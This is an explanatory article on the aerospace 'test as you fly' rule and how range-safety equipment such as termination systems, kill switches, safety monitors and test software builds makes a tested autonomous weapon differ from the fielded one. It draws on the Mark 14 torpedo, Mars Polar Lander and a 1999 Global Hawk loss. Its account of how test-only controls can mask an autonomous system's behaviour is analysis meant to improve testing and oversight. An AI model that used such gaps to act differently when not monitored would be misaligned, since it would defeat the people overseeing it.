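# Test as you fly, and the safety equipment that changes autonomous weapons under test

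## What does "test as you fly" require?

"Test as you fly" is an aerospace engineering rule that engineers should test a system in the same configuration, conditions and sequence in which its users will operate it. A test that omits part of real use will miss any fault that only that part triggers. Spacecraft engineers, who can seldom repair what they have launched, have worked out the rule in great detail, and the US armed forces apply a version of it to the weapons they buy.

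Autonomous weapons are hard to test this way. Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A faulty one could kill people on or near the test range, so test teams add safety equipment and software: a kill switch to stop the weapon, a safety monitor to override its commands, and a boundary to keep it inside an approved area. The weapon that users receive may have none of these, or different ones. The fielded configuration is the hardware, software and settings of the weapon as users receive it. The configuration gap is the set of differences between the fielded configuration and the weapon tested on the range.

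### Where the rule came from

Engineers used the phrase "test as you fly" before anyone had defined it precisely. Julia White of the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space programmes, collected about two dozen expressions that people used for the idea or confused with it. White (2010) pointed out in *Test Like You Fly* that a contractor might run a six-hour test and call it "days in the life" of the satellite. She preferred "test like you fly", which means the same thing, because some readers took "test as you fly" to mean testing during a flight.

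The Aerospace Corporation turned the slogan into a procedure over about ten years. White and a colleague, Charles Wright, wrote a handbook chapter on it in 2006. A travelling briefing followed in 2007, and government and industry engineers discussed the subject at a workshop in May 2008. The fullest statement of the procedure is *The Test Like You Fly Process Guide* (White and Tilney, 2016).

White and Tilney were responding to a run of spacecraft and rockets that had passed their tests and failed anyway. Conventional testing checks a system against its written requirements, usually one at a time, and engineers like to vary a single condition while holding the rest steady. That is a good way to find out what each condition does, but in flight many conditions change together, and the order of events matters. White and Tilney cite one programme that ran its test scripts in alphabetical order.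 They want engineers to ask whether the people and equipment together can carry out the mission, as well as whether the system meets its requirements.

There is some evidence that asking the second question is worthwhile. White and Tilney report on 50 end-to-end tests of 23 spacecraft, in which a ground station operated the vehicle in its factory, sometimes for weeks. The spacecraft had already passed the usual checks against requirements, but the end-to-end tests still found an average of 3.6 faults each that would have impaired the primary mission. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of those faults a cheaper test would have caught.

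### What "like" covers

The most obvious requirement is to test the configuration that will fly, including the actual hardware, the final version of the software, and the ground equipment that will control the vehicle. Simulators and engineering models are necessary in development, but testing on them cannot reveal a fault that exists only in the flight article.

The test should also reproduce the flight environment, which even a demanding test can fail to do. In a standard acoustic test, engineers expose a satellite to constant sound from all directions for 60 seconds. A real ascent can last up to 60 minutes, with varying sound levels and shocks as stages separate. In a thermal vacuum chamber, a satellite goes through four to eight cycles of heat and cold, compared with hundreds or thousands in orbit. These tests prove a design and catch bad workmanship, but White and Tilney do not count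 them as "like you fly" unless someone has built the mission into them.

White treats time as central to testing as you fly, and a small research satellite, STEP Mission 1, shows why. Its builders repeatedly simulated a 102-minute orbit in the vacuum chamber, resetting the clock to zero after each one. They had separately confirmed that the ground station could send commands and read the replies. The managers did not think this was enough evidence that the satellite could sustain normal operations, so they paid for another test that ran for 12 hours with a continuous clock. About 20 minutes into the second orbit, data from the secondary instruments began to overwrite data from the main one. Repeating single orbits would not have exposed this fault, and nobody could have corrected it after launch.

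Two further elements, initial conditions and people, are easy to overlook. Initial conditions are the state a system is in when an activity begins, such as how long it has been switched off or which mode it has just left. In a test "like you fly", the future operators run the system using the procedures they will use in the mission, whereas in an ordinary factory test, specialist staff work from test scripts.

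"Test what you fly" is a narrower demand that White treats as part of the larger rule. It requires testing the actual article that will fly, and testing it again if anyone changes it. *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, a NASA paper on the Artemis Moon programme by Gill, Gurecki and colleagues, gives an example from the space shuttle. Before flight STS-93, technicians plugged two damaged oxygen tubes in one of Columbia's engines with metal pins. They treated this as a standard repair, so nobody fired the engine on the ground afterwards. In flight, a pin came out and damaged the engine nozzle. Over the years, 19 such pins had come loose on the test stand, all but one in the first firing after the repair, so a single firing would probably have exposed the problem.

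STEP Mission 1 nearly failed for the opposite reason. Its builders had the right satellite in the chamber but ran it on the wrong timeline. Safety equipment can cause both problems when a team tests an autonomous weapon. Adding a kill switch changes the weapon being tested, and using the switch changes the test by ending the run early.

### How the procedure works

White laid out nine steps in 2010. White and Tilney later merged three of them, which leaves seven.

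1. **Describe the system and its mission.** The team writes a timeline and marks two kinds of event on it: those the mission cannot survive without, and those that will happen for the first time.
2. **Imagine the failures.** Engineers meet before launch as if they were an accident board, suppose that the mission has been lost, and work back to possible causes. The team behind NASA's Mars Odyssey began this practice after two Mars missions failed in 1999.
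3. **Match events to tests.** For each event the team asks whether physics allows a realistic test, whether the resources exist, whether the test would be sensitive to the fault in question, and whether the answer is worth the cost.
4. **Plan the tests as a set.** Someone has to trade realism against time, money and equipment across the whole programme.
5. **Design each test.** This includes choosing simulators, power supplies and recording equipment, and listing every way in which the test will differ from the mission.
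6. **Run and evaluate it.** Engineers check the content of the results (a file of the right size may hold the wrong data) and decide what to repeat after any change.
7. **Manage what is left.** For each fault that the tests could have missed, the team looks for other evidence or passes the risk up to someone with authority to accept it.

The third step decides how much of the mission a test can reproduce, and an earlier set of slides makes it easiest to see. White (2008), in *"Test Like You Fly" Philosophy Applied to Ground Segment Testing*, drew a matrix with thirteen mission events down the side and seven aspects of flight across the top: environments, configuration, timeline, time, concurrency, initial conditions and transactions. White marked each cell "can", "can't" or "should". Here are five of the rows, with the aspects sorted by their mark:

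| Event | Marked "can't" | Marked "should" | Marked "can" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent | Configuration | Concurrency | The other five |
| Deployment | None | Environments, configuration | The other five |
| Finding the Sun | Environments | None | The other six |
| First contact | None | None | All seven |
| Normal mode | None | Time | The other six |

"Concurrency" means activities that run at the same time, and "transactions" are exchanges between parts of the system, such as a command and its reply. The chart doesn't define "should", which most likely means that a realistic test is possible and desirable but the programme hasn't yet committed to it. Cells that the team can and will test as flown become tests, while those it can't or won't test that way become exceptions, all of which White sends on to a fault analysis.

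An exception is a specific difference between a test and the mission activity it represents. White and Tilney want engineers to ask what kinds of fault the difference could hide, what the worst result of such a fault would be, and whether the fault might appear only in combination with another missing condition. Engineers can drop exceptions with no credible link to a critical fault, but they need other evidence to cover the rest. Large solar panels are a typical example, since most don't fit unfolded inside a vacuum chamber. Engineers can unfold them at room pressure, test smaller pieces in vacuum, model the clearances, and rehearse with the ground crew what to do if a panel sticks, though each of these substitutes has its own exceptions.

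White and Tilney advise a programme that insists on giving a critical flaw a probability to use 50 percent, because the flaw either exists or does not. That doesn't follow, since two possible outcomes need not be equally likely. The figure is still somewhat useful as a convention, because it stops a manager from dismissing a fatal flaw as improbable. White and Tilney believe that engineers would have rated the flaws behind the earlier losses as improbable too.

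The method applies fairly easily to weapons. For an autonomous drone, the rows might be launch, search, target selection, attack and loss of the radio link. If the test range requires a safety monitor that can override the drone's commands, the team marks target selection as "can't" under configuration and must ask which bad selections the monitor might correct before anyone sees them.

### Mars Polar Lander

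NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed on Mars in 1999. Its hardware and software were supposed to sense touchdown and immediately shut off the descent engines. In such a system, a false touchdown reading is especially dangerous because it shuts off the engines while the lander is still in the air.

According to White and Tilney, a realistic test during development had found a hardware problem, and the engineers changed the design to correct it but decided not to repeat the test. The first problem had been masking a second one in how the hardware and software worked together. Correcting the first allowed the second to occur, and the test they didn't repeat was the only one that might have caught it. The lander left for Mars with shutdown logic that nobody had tested on the complete vehicle in its flight configuration.

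The team ran a realistic test, and it found a real fault. Their mistake was to keep relying on the result after repairs had changed the vehicle. Late repairs generally carry this risk. White cites Aerospace Corporation studies in which units that were significantly reworked and reinstalled late in testing were three times as likely as normal to have a problem in flight.

The same reasoning applies to removing test equipment. If a team tests an autonomous weapon with a safety monitor, then removes the monitor and loads the software meant for users, the weapon has no test record in its new state. Anything the monitor had prevented can now happen. Masked behaviour is behaviour the fielded weapon would show but the test setup prevents or hides.

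### What American rules demand of a weapon test

Weapons in the United States go through two broad kinds of test. In developmental test, engineers check a design against its technical requirements and look for faults while they can still change it cheaply. In operational test, a military test agency has trained service members use the weapon to find out whether they can do their job with it under conditions like those of war. Developmental testers can use prototypes and partial systems much more freely than operational testers can.

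The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this work under Sections 139, 4171 and 4172 of Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces. Section 4172 covers tests of how well a system survives attack and destroys its targets, and it calls for testing a complete, combat-loaded system. The Secretary of Defense can waive that only by certifying the waiver and explaining to Congress how the department will evaluate the system instead.

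*DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets out the Department of Defense's detailed rules. Before a major weapon goes into full-rate production, the test agency must put it through initial operational test, using either production systems or "production-representative" articles. Production-representative hardware is assembled with the parts, tools and manufacturing processes intended for full production, and loaded with the intended production software. Trained operators must use the weapon in field tests under realistic combat conditions, against representative threats and targets. The contractor's employees may take part only as far as they would in a real deployment. These rules are very close to White's list, which also includes people.

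A test article can differ from the production weapon and still count as "representative" if the officials in charge judge that the difference doesn't matter. For example, the Department of Defense explicitly requires the test agency and the Director to review any major change a contractor makes to the manufacturing process that may affect performance. Whether a weapon with an added kill switch is still representative is a similar question of judgement, and the answer depends on what else the switch changes.

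The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is a companion to the instruction for AI, issued the same day, 9 December 2024. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and defines autonomous systems as those with authority to make decisions without human intervention. Testers must evaluate an AI model as part of the complete system, in its planned operational hardware and software, and must keep back a set of test data that the developers never see. They must also allow for changes that occur when engineers compress or convert a model to run on a different machine. A compressed model is an example of a configuration gap that involves no safety equipment.

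The manual's procedures concentrate on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as an image classifier does. The Department of Defense expressly excluded reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, along with generative AI and "other advanced types of AI", and promised to update the manual when test procedures for them mature. A weapon that learned its manoeuvres by reinforcement still falls under Instruction 5000.98, so its testers must still use a representative article and realistic conditions, but they have no AI-specific procedure for doing so.

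It is unclear whether the department has since closed this gap. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff, shows no revision of the instruction or the manual between December 2024 and April 2026. This is weak evidence about the manual, since the log doesn't list its original release either. In February 2025 the department published separate guidance for the earlier stage of testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which encourages programmes to involve testers early and to supplement physical tests with mathematical proof methods.

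### Where realism meets range safety

White's 2010 briefing gives four principles for testing spacecraft, and the second limits the first. The first is that a system should never meet an expected operation or stress for the first time in flight. The second is to "do only smart things with the space system", by which White means that realism does not justify exposing flight hardware to conditions known to damage it. Testing an uncrewed satellite in a factory mostly endangers the satellite, but testing an armed machine that picks its own targets also endangers the test crew and anyone living near the range.

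Range safety is the organisation and rules that keep a test's hazards inside an approved area. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 gives it one line in a list of what a test plan must contain, which says testers must define their infrastructure "with consideration for test range plans and safety". The weapon may already have some of the safety features that range safety officers want, because the department's principles for AI include the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that misbehaves. But a range safety officer has reason to want a way to stop the weapon even if its own computer has failed, such as a flight termination system, and the fielded version may not have one.

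The two sets of rules conflict. The operational test agency needs the production weapon, running its production software and free to behave as it would in combat, while the range safety officer needs extra equipment on board and limits on where the weapon can go and what it can do. Both have good reasons, but on a live range the safety officer's requirements have to come first. By White's method, each addition is then an exception to the realistic test, and the team has to work out which faults that addition could hide.

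## What is changed on an autonomous weapon before a live test?

On 15 June 1993 a Minuteman I missile took off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California and headed toward populated areas. Range safety officers destroyed it by sending a command to the destruct system it carried for the flight. A destruct system is one of several things a test crew adds to a weapon before firing it on a live range.

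An autonomous weapon needs similar equipment and often more. This safety instrumentation includes radio receivers, explosive charges, batteries, transmitters and software limits, and some of it only records what the weapon does. The team also restricts where the weapon may go and what it may attack, and often removes the warhead.

### Why ranges insist

In 2000 the two main American launch ranges, based at Vandenberg and Cape Canaveral, allowed fewer than 30 expected public casualties per million launches, according to the National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000). At 33 launches a year, that limit is equivalent to about one serious injury or death in a thousand years. It mattered for weapons as well as space rockets because the Vandenberg range hosted all test launches of US intercontinental ballistic missiles and the Cape Canaveral range hosted those of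 the submarine-launched Trident.

One stray missile over a town could far exceed that allowance, so range officers need a way to shut down its engines and make it fall somewhere safe. By 2000, no launch accident in the US space programme had killed or seriously injured a member of the public or a launch worker. The early ranges were also in isolated places, so it is hard to tell how much the destruct systems contributed to this record.

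Autonomy makes it harder for the range officer to recognize a fault. A ballistic missile has a planned path, so a large departure from it is obvious. An autonomous weapon may choose its own route, so the officer can't easily tell whether an unexpected turn is part of that route or a fault. The officer can still see when the weapon is about to cross a boundary, which is a reason to rely on boundaries and a kill switch.

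The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), usually known as standard 319, sets shared rules for these systems at American ranges. It bars a range commander from handing responsibility for safety to the weapon's developer, and it gives range staff control of the termination system. The standard applies only where the local range safety office decides a vehicle needs such a system. The office can also adapt the rules to the vehicle if the result is about as safe.

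### The parts of a flight termination system

A flight termination system is an independent on-board system that ends a flight, on command or by its own rules, when the vehicle becomes dangerous. Its receiver picks up coded radio signals, commonly at 421, 425 or 428 megahertz. *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS) Flight Demonstration and Results* (Tow and Arce, 2008) explains that the standard analogue type responds to three tones in a simple sequence. A newer type accepts only encrypted digital messages addressed to a particular vehicle. Accidental terminations of a Global Hawk surveillance drone in 1999 and a Strategic Target System missile in 2001 prompted the development of this newer type.

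The antennas have to work whichever way the vehicle is pointing, including when it is tumbling. The Range Commanders Council requires a signal at least 12 decibels (about 16 times the power) above the minimum for reliable operation, over 95 percent of the directions around the vehicle. A small airframe may need antennas on more than one side to meet this requirement.

The system has its own batteries, so a fault in the weapon's power supply can't disable it. Where the council requires duplicate systems, each has its own power source, cables and connectors, and engineers mount the systems as far apart as they can. Ranges may relax the requirement for physical duplication for tactical weapons and small vehicles.

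The termination system's arming logic guards against accidents. The receiver must process a valid "arm" command before it will accept "terminate". If the system uses explosives, a mechanical barrier or a break in the firing circuit keeps them safe on the ground. The crew normally arms the termination system before the engine's ignition circuits, so that the vehicle cannot fly without an armed termination system. If the engine lights only after the vehicle starts to move, as on a missile dropped from an aircraft, an interlock must block ignition until the termination system is ready.

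How the system ends the flight depends on the vehicle. On a solid-fuel missile, charges break open the motor so that it loses thrust. On a liquid-fuelled missile, the system usually stops the engine and disperses the propellant, though some ranges accept a shutdown alone. An aircraft may need no explosives, because the system can force its control surfaces into a position that prevents gliding. The action must always be irreversible. Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between command and action, during which a missile flying at 1,000 metres a second can cover 250 metres.

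The council requires "autonomously piloted" vehicles to have a dedicated radio uplink as one of their means of termination. A remotely piloted vehicle with an autopilot can use its ordinary control link as the backup. If it does, that link needs its own termination function, and the independent system must take priority over it. Engineers therefore have to change or certify part of the vehicle's own control system as well as add separate safety equipment.

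### When the signal stops

Many termination systems also have a fail-safe that acts when the signal is lost. The ground station transmits a continuous tone or repeated message throughout the flight. If the receiver loses it for longer than a set time, the system arms itself and ends the flight. Engineers set that time according to the vehicle's performance, since a fast vehicle can reach the boundary sooner. A similar circuit ends the flight if the battery voltage falls too low, before the receiver loses power.

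The fail-safe acts when a receiver loses its signal, so a short radio fade could destroy a working weapon. To reduce that risk, engineers can connect two receivers so that the fail-safe acts only when both have lost the signal. The crew enables the fail-safe only around the moment of launch. Even so, the Range Commanders Council requires the developer to accept the risk that the fail-safe will end a good flight.

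An autonomously piloted vehicle that loses its termination uplink during a test must stay within the area that the range has evacuated. In combat, its users may instead want it to continue its mission when an enemy jams its radio, and the ability to do so is one attraction of an autonomous weapon. Testers can cut the weapon's own data link to see what it does, but the termination link must stay up, so they can't easily reproduce a battlefield where the weapon receives no radio signals at all.

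### What 0.999 means

Standard 319 requires a flight termination system to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 percent confidence, and the June 2025 edition keeps that figure. A system with a reliability of 0.999 fails, on average, once in a thousand attempts. Because of the confidence requirement, an engineer's best estimate has to be higher than 0.999, so that the lower end of the range of uncertainty reaches that figure.

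Proving a reliability of 0.999 with 95 percent confidence by trials alone would be impractical. A system with a true reliability of exactly 0.999 has a 0.999ⁿ chance of working *n* times in a row. That chance first falls below 5 percent at *n* = 2,995, so the developer would need 2,995 consecutive successes. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to more than 4,700.

The Range Commanders Council therefore usually treats the requirement as met, without direct proof, if the developer follows the design rules, tests the components thoroughly and checks the whole system before flight. For example, a typical electronic component for a single flight goes through 8 cycles of heat and cold in acceptance testing, and its design has to survive 24 in the harsher qualification tests.

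Duplication also helps. If two systems failed independently, each would need to work only about 96.8 percent of the time for at least one to work 99.9 percent of the time. But a fire or a bad batch of parts can disable both, which invalidates the calculation. The 0.999 figure is therefore a demanding design target supported by analysis and component tests, not a measured rate. It also excludes the ground equipment, for which the National Research Council gave a separate 0.999 in 2000. Including that equipment lowers the figure for the whole chain to about 0.998.

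Meeting the standard can make the tested weapon differ more from the fielded one. The developer must measure vibration at the relevant places in the vehicle on at least three flights, which requires sensors that the fielded weapon may not need. If the developer changes an approved termination system, including its software, every range involved must approve it again. A programme therefore has a strong reason to avoid changing the safety equipment, even while the weapon's own software keeps changing.

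### Termination without a radio link

An autonomous flight termination system is carried on the vehicle and determines whether to end the flight. Before the test, engineers load it with fixed rules, including boundaries. It calculates the vehicle's position from at least two independent tracking sources, such as satellite navigation and inertial sensors, and ends the flight if the vehicle violates a rule, flies erratically or starts to break up. The system is separate from the software that chooses the weapon's targets.

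The main argument for using it on missiles is distance. Ground radio links become unreliable beyond the horizon, typically 40 to 60 kilometres away, according to Agte, Santos and Marzolf (2025), in *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems*. Many newer weapons fly much farther. A test range can extend its links with relay aircraft, but these need crews, fuel and coordination. A geostationary satellite adds at least 240 milliseconds to a round trip, before any processing.

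NASA flew its first test unit of this technology on a sounding rocket from White Sands, New Mexico, in April 2006, and such systems are now standard on American space launches. The Space Force told space launch users of both coastal ranges to switch to them by 1 October 2025, in a notice on *Flight Termination System*, a web portal run by Space Launch Delta 30, the unit in charge of the Vandenberg range.

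Agte and colleagues report that the other armed services had not made the change by December 2025. They give no single reason, but some obstacles are clear. The Range Commanders Council requires specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range before an autonomous system can replace the radio-commanded one. Designers of missile test kits already struggle with limits on size, weight and power, and an autonomous system adds trackers and processors. Rules are probably also easier to write for a rocket with a planned path than for a weapon whose route depends on its target.

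Agte and colleagues want the military to adopt on-board systems, and they make a good argument that radio links increasingly can't reach far enough. Their case on cost is weaker, because they say the savings depend on the mission and give no figure for a missile test range. They also accept that an on-board system moves much of the complexity from the ground to certifying the vehicle.

### Telemetry in place of the warhead

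Telemetry is the transmission of measurements from the weapon during the test. Engineers need it because the weapon may destroy itself and any recorder it carries. On many guided missiles, the transmitter and its electronics replace the warhead, which removes the most dangerous part of the weapon and makes room for the instruments.

The Air Force modifies missiles even for tests that are supposed to measure the weapon's reliability in service. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Minuteman III test missile launches from Vandenberg* describes an unarmed missile whose re-entry vehicle, the part that would carry a nuclear warhead in war, contained a telemetry package. Geoffroy's *Vandenberg successfully launches Minuteman III* reports that a specialist squadron installed tracking, telemetry and command destruct systems on the missile before another operational test.

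Telemetry and termination equipment often come as a single kit, and support for new kits can continue after production of the weapon ends. Manufacture of the AGM-88 HARM, a missile that homes on enemy radars, stopped in the early 2000s, but Agte and colleagues report that a production team still supports new test kits for it. Engineers working on the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, built an encrypted termination receiver into its existing test package. Tow and Arce report that they used it to terminate a missile in a live firing on 16 October 2007. The engineers also expected the new package to let them extend missions by adjusting the power of the telemetry transmitter, which suggests that the transmitter draws enough power to limit some tests.

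Without its warhead, a missile may have a different weight and balance, which designers can correct with ballast. A telemetry kit can show that the missile reached the target, but testers need a live warhead to find out what the explosion does to the target. The law therefore requires survivability and lethality tests of a complete, combat-loaded system.

Test equipment is also one more possible cause for investigators to consider when a flight goes wrong. The California news site Noozhawk reported that in 2018 range officers destroyed a Minuteman III about four minutes after launch, using ordnance that the missiles carry for test flights. They terminated another Minuteman III flight in November 2023. Air Force officials said afterwards, in a statement that Noozhawk published, that an anomaly could come from the missile or the test equipment.

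### A link for the range only

Public documents seldom show whether a particular kill switch stays on the fielded weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Spectrum Certification / Equipment Characteristics Cover Page* (2018) is an exception. It is a January 2018 application for radio frequencies for an Army programme called Kinetic Drone Defeat Phase 2, and covered an armed air vehicle at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The project engineer listed was from the weapons maker Raytheon. The applicant described the radio link as a flight termination system "for flight test range use only, not tactically deployed", and answered "No" under wartime use.

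A commercial transmitter on the ground sent commands through a directional antenna to a receiver and whip antenna on the aircraft, at an estimated cost of $1,000. This equipment was much simpler than the duplicated, heavily tested system in standard 319, perhaps because ranges have latitude with small vehicles. The link gave someone on the ground an independent way to end the flight, but the applicant did not expect to provide it in war.

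The applicant answered "Yes" on the form when asked whether the equipment was intended for the operational inventory. This is puzzling, but the same application covered the vehicle's radar seeker, which guides it to its target, so the answer may refer to the seeker.

### Stops, safety pilots and test software

A ground vehicle, unlike an aircraft, can usually stop without endangering people below, so its kill switch can be simpler and reversible. A typical ground robot has emergency-stop buttons on its body, and a safety operator carries a radio version. Pressing either cuts power to the drive motors and applies the brakes. On an armed robot, the stop must also break the firing circuit, because a stationary vehicle can still shoot. An uncrewed boat drifts after its engine stops, so the test crew may need a recovery boat nearby. If the kill switch works by interrupting a continuous radio signal,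 the vehicle will also stop whenever a hill or a wave blocks that signal.

In flight tests, people can do some of the work of safety equipment. The US Air Force flies experimental autonomy software on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter with a safety pilot on board who can take back control. The crew of a chase aircraft can follow an uncrewed vehicle and warn the range about damage or erratic flight, although the test vehicle's sensors may detect the chase aircraft. The Range Commanders Council decides case by case what termination equipment a crewed vehicle needs. A vehicle that could carry a crew but flies without one must meet all the usual requirements.

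Software changes can't be seen from outside the weapon. A test build is a version of the software with logging, limits or switches that the fielded version lacks. It might record the confidence level the software assigned to each target, reject targets outside an approved list, or accept a command to return home. Some teams also add a safety monitor, such as the Watchdog in TACE, a test system from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. These additions take processor time and can alter the timing of the software under test.

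Part of a test build may fall under standard 319. The council applies its software rules to code outside the termination system if that code controls the system, such as code in the guidance computer that makes the termination system safe. This code needs independent checking, which the developer must repeat after any modification.

### Recent shots from uncrewed aircraft

Two uncrewed combat aircraft fired air-to-air missiles at jet-powered targets in late 2025. At the end of November, the Turkish manufacturer Baykar announced that its Kızılelma had hit its target. In December, Boeing and the Royal Australian Air Force announced that an MQ-28 Ghost Bat had destroyed a target drone with an AMRAAM. Boeing said an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar aircraft, took charge of the MQ-28 for safety and authorised the shot.

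That account identifies a person who could have withheld permission to fire. It doesn't establish what would have ended the flight if the MQ-28 had stopped responding to commands, or whether the aircraft's customers will receive the same equipment. In a shot like this, the aircraft, the missile and the target may also each need their own termination system.

### What each change alters

The size of an addition is a poor guide to how much it affects the weapon's decisions. A termination system with its own receiver, batteries and explosives may leave the autonomy's inputs unchanged until someone uses it, while a few lines of code in a test build can change both what the weapon detects and what it is allowed to do in response. The table lists typical effects, and a particular design may differ.

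| Change | Mass and shape | Power and radio emissions | Computing load | Information reaching the autonomy | Final authority over commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-commanded termination system | Adds receiver, antennas, batteries and sometimes explosives | Uses its own batteries and a ground transmitter | None if fully separate | None if fully separate | Range officer or loss of signal can end the flight |
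| Autonomous termination system | Adds computers, trackers and batteries | Uses its own batteries | None if fully separate | None if fully separate | Fixed on-board rules can end the flight |
| Telemetry kit in place of warhead | Can shift weight and balance | Adds a transmitter | Weapon's computer may have to supply data | Usually none | None |
| Emergency stop on a ground or sea vehicle | Adds buttons and a receiver | Adds a radio link | Little | Little | Safety operator can halt the vehicle |
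| Safety pilot | Needs a cockpit and controls | Little | Little | Little | Pilot can take over |
| Chase aircraft | None | Adds emissions nearby | None | Sensors may detect it | None, unless its crew holds a stop control |
| Safety monitor | Little | Little | Adds continuous checks | Varies with the design | Monitor can replace commands |
| Test build | None | Little | Adds logging and checks | May add or filter data | May refuse commands |
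| Boundaries and simulated targets | None | May add a data link | Adds some processing | Changes what the weapon can find | May block movement or attack |

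## Have test-only changes hidden or caused failures in real systems?

Test-only changes have both hidden and caused failures. Lightweight practice heads helped hide a fault in an American torpedo until submarines fired it in war, and a termination system destroyed a Global Hawk drone that was flying normally. Testers can also remove a protection that a vehicle already has, as Uber did with the car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

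### A hidden fault: the Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the US Navy's standard submarine torpedo when the United States entered the Second World War. Its designers meant it to explode beneath a ship, because an explosion there does more damage than one against the side. A magnetic exploder would detect the hull as the torpedo passed under it and set off the warhead.

Torpedoes were expensive, so the Navy wanted them back after each test. A first-hand account from the Destroyer History Foundation puts the price at $10,000 to $15,000 and describes how they were recovered. The crew replaced the warhead with an exercise head of the same shape, filled with water. At the end of its run, the torpedo pushed the water out and floated to the surface, where a boat picked it up. But the exercise head was lighter than a live warhead, and the Naval Undersea Museum says this is why torpedoes with live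 warheads ran deeper than they were set to run.

The test instruments did not reveal the error. The depth recorder in the exercise head measured depth by sensing water pressure, as did the torpedo's own depth control. Water flowing past a moving torpedo changes the pressure at its skin, so a gauge that is accurate at rest can be wrong at speed. The usual explanation is that the recorder and the depth control had similar errors. Their readings agreed, and the engineers concluded that the torpedo was at the right depth.

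According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, an upward-looking camera replaced the magnetic sensor in tests, and the torpedoes passed under the target ships as intended. The camera could show that a torpedo had gone under a ship, but not whether a real exploder would have worked at that distance, so even a torpedo running much too deep could look like a success. The first-hand account mentions a separate check of the exploder against a simulated steel hull, so the Navy had tested that part to some extent, but it had not tested the complete weapon with its warhead.

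Submarine crews soon suspected that their torpedoes were running too deep. The Navy's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, ran more tests in February and March 1942 and found a depth error of four feet. According to the history blog Weapons and Warfare, the station and the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's weapons, blamed the light test heads. They had recognised a real difference between the test torpedoes and those used in combat, but they greatly underestimated the error.

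In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken command of American submarines in the Southwest Pacific, ordered his own tests. At Albany in Australia, USS *Skipjack* fired a torpedo set for 10 feet at a net 850 yards away. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* records that the torpedo cut a hole at 25 feet and that several more shots gave similar results. The net was a good instrument because it showed the torpedo's depth without relying on a pressure gauge.

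The Bureau rejected the results because it doubted the torpedoes' trim, the balance of weight that keeps a torpedo level. The objection was fair for a test with an exercise head, but it also applied to the Bureau's own tests. Lockwood's staff modified the exercise head to address the objection and fired again, and the torpedoes still ran deep.

By the time of these tests, Pacific Fleet submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production, and had sunk very little. According to the naval reference site NavWeaps, the official announcement of a 10-foot error came in August 1942. The Navy then gave its submarines new depth calibrations.

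It is hard to say how much of the error came from the light heads. War History Online's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal of 1941-43* puts the full error at 10 to 11 feet and notes that weight was not the only cause. Subtracting Newport's four-foot figure would not isolate the effect of weight, because Newport may have used a faulty gauge to get that figure.

The Mark 14's exploders were also faulty. Its magnetic exploder often went off early, as much as 50 feet from the target, and the Navy ordered crews to disable it in June 1943. The contact exploder, which was supposed to fire on impact, was unreliable until September 1943. The Naval History and Heritage Command says the torpedo's flaws masked each other. For example, a torpedo that passes well below a ship can't reveal a bad contact exploder, because it never hits the ship. One fault similarly masked another on Mars Polar Lander.

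Enough tests with live warheads would probably have exposed all three faults before the war. The Japanese navy carried out extensive live firings against target ships, but the US Navy was short of money and afraid of using up its small stock of torpedoes.

### A created failure: the Global Hawk

On 29 March 1999 the US Air Force lost the second Global Hawk, a high-altitude reconnaissance drone then in development. *Global Hawk UAV crashes at Edwards* (Baker, 1999) reports that the drone had taken off from Edwards Air Force Base in California about 20 minutes earlier and that the crash hurt nobody on the ground. At 41,000 feet the drone rolled over and went into a vertical dive. Thompson reported in *The Pentagon Capers* that it also shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral.

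These actions followed a termination command from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where range staff were testing a transmitter for Global Hawk flights there the following month. They did not know that a Global Hawk was already flying over China Lake, a naval range in California. According to *Innovative Development*, a RAND study of the flight test programme, the drone "responded exactly as designed". Without a termination receiver, it would have flown through the signal unharmed.

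The Air Force had put Edwards and Nellis in separate zones for coordinating radio frequencies and required users to avoid conflicts only within their own zone. This was reasonable for low-flying vehicles. Over flat ground, the horizon is about 60 kilometres away at 1,000 feet but about 400 kilometres away at 41,000 feet. The Nellis transmitter was more than 250 kilometres from the Global Hawk, but the drone was high enough to receive its signals, even though Nellis was not involved in the flight.

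Published accounts disagree about what happened inside the receiver. Norris, a journalist at *Flight International*, reported the manufacturer's early explanation that a banking turn had briefly cut off a protective signal. The Associated Press (1999) reported the accident board's finding that the drone had flown too high to receive the signal from Edwards and had picked up the next strongest one. But *Flight International* later reported that no termination transmitter at Edwards was operating during the flight, which would mean there was no protective signal from Edwards to lose. The accounts agree that the drone obeyed a command from another test.

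The schedule may have contributed. The contractor, Ryan, was repeating a flight that it had abandoned three days earlier, and the person who normally coordinated frequencies at Edwards was on leave. The accident report faulted Ryan for not following the notification procedure for the revised mission, but some participants told RAND that Ryan had given the necessary information to the right office.

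Equipment meant to protect people from a faulty drone had destroyed a working one. The Air Force put the loss at $45 million, including the only complete set of sensors. Engineers had not yet tested the optical and infrared sensor enough to establish its performance, and they had no other available at the time to finish the tests.

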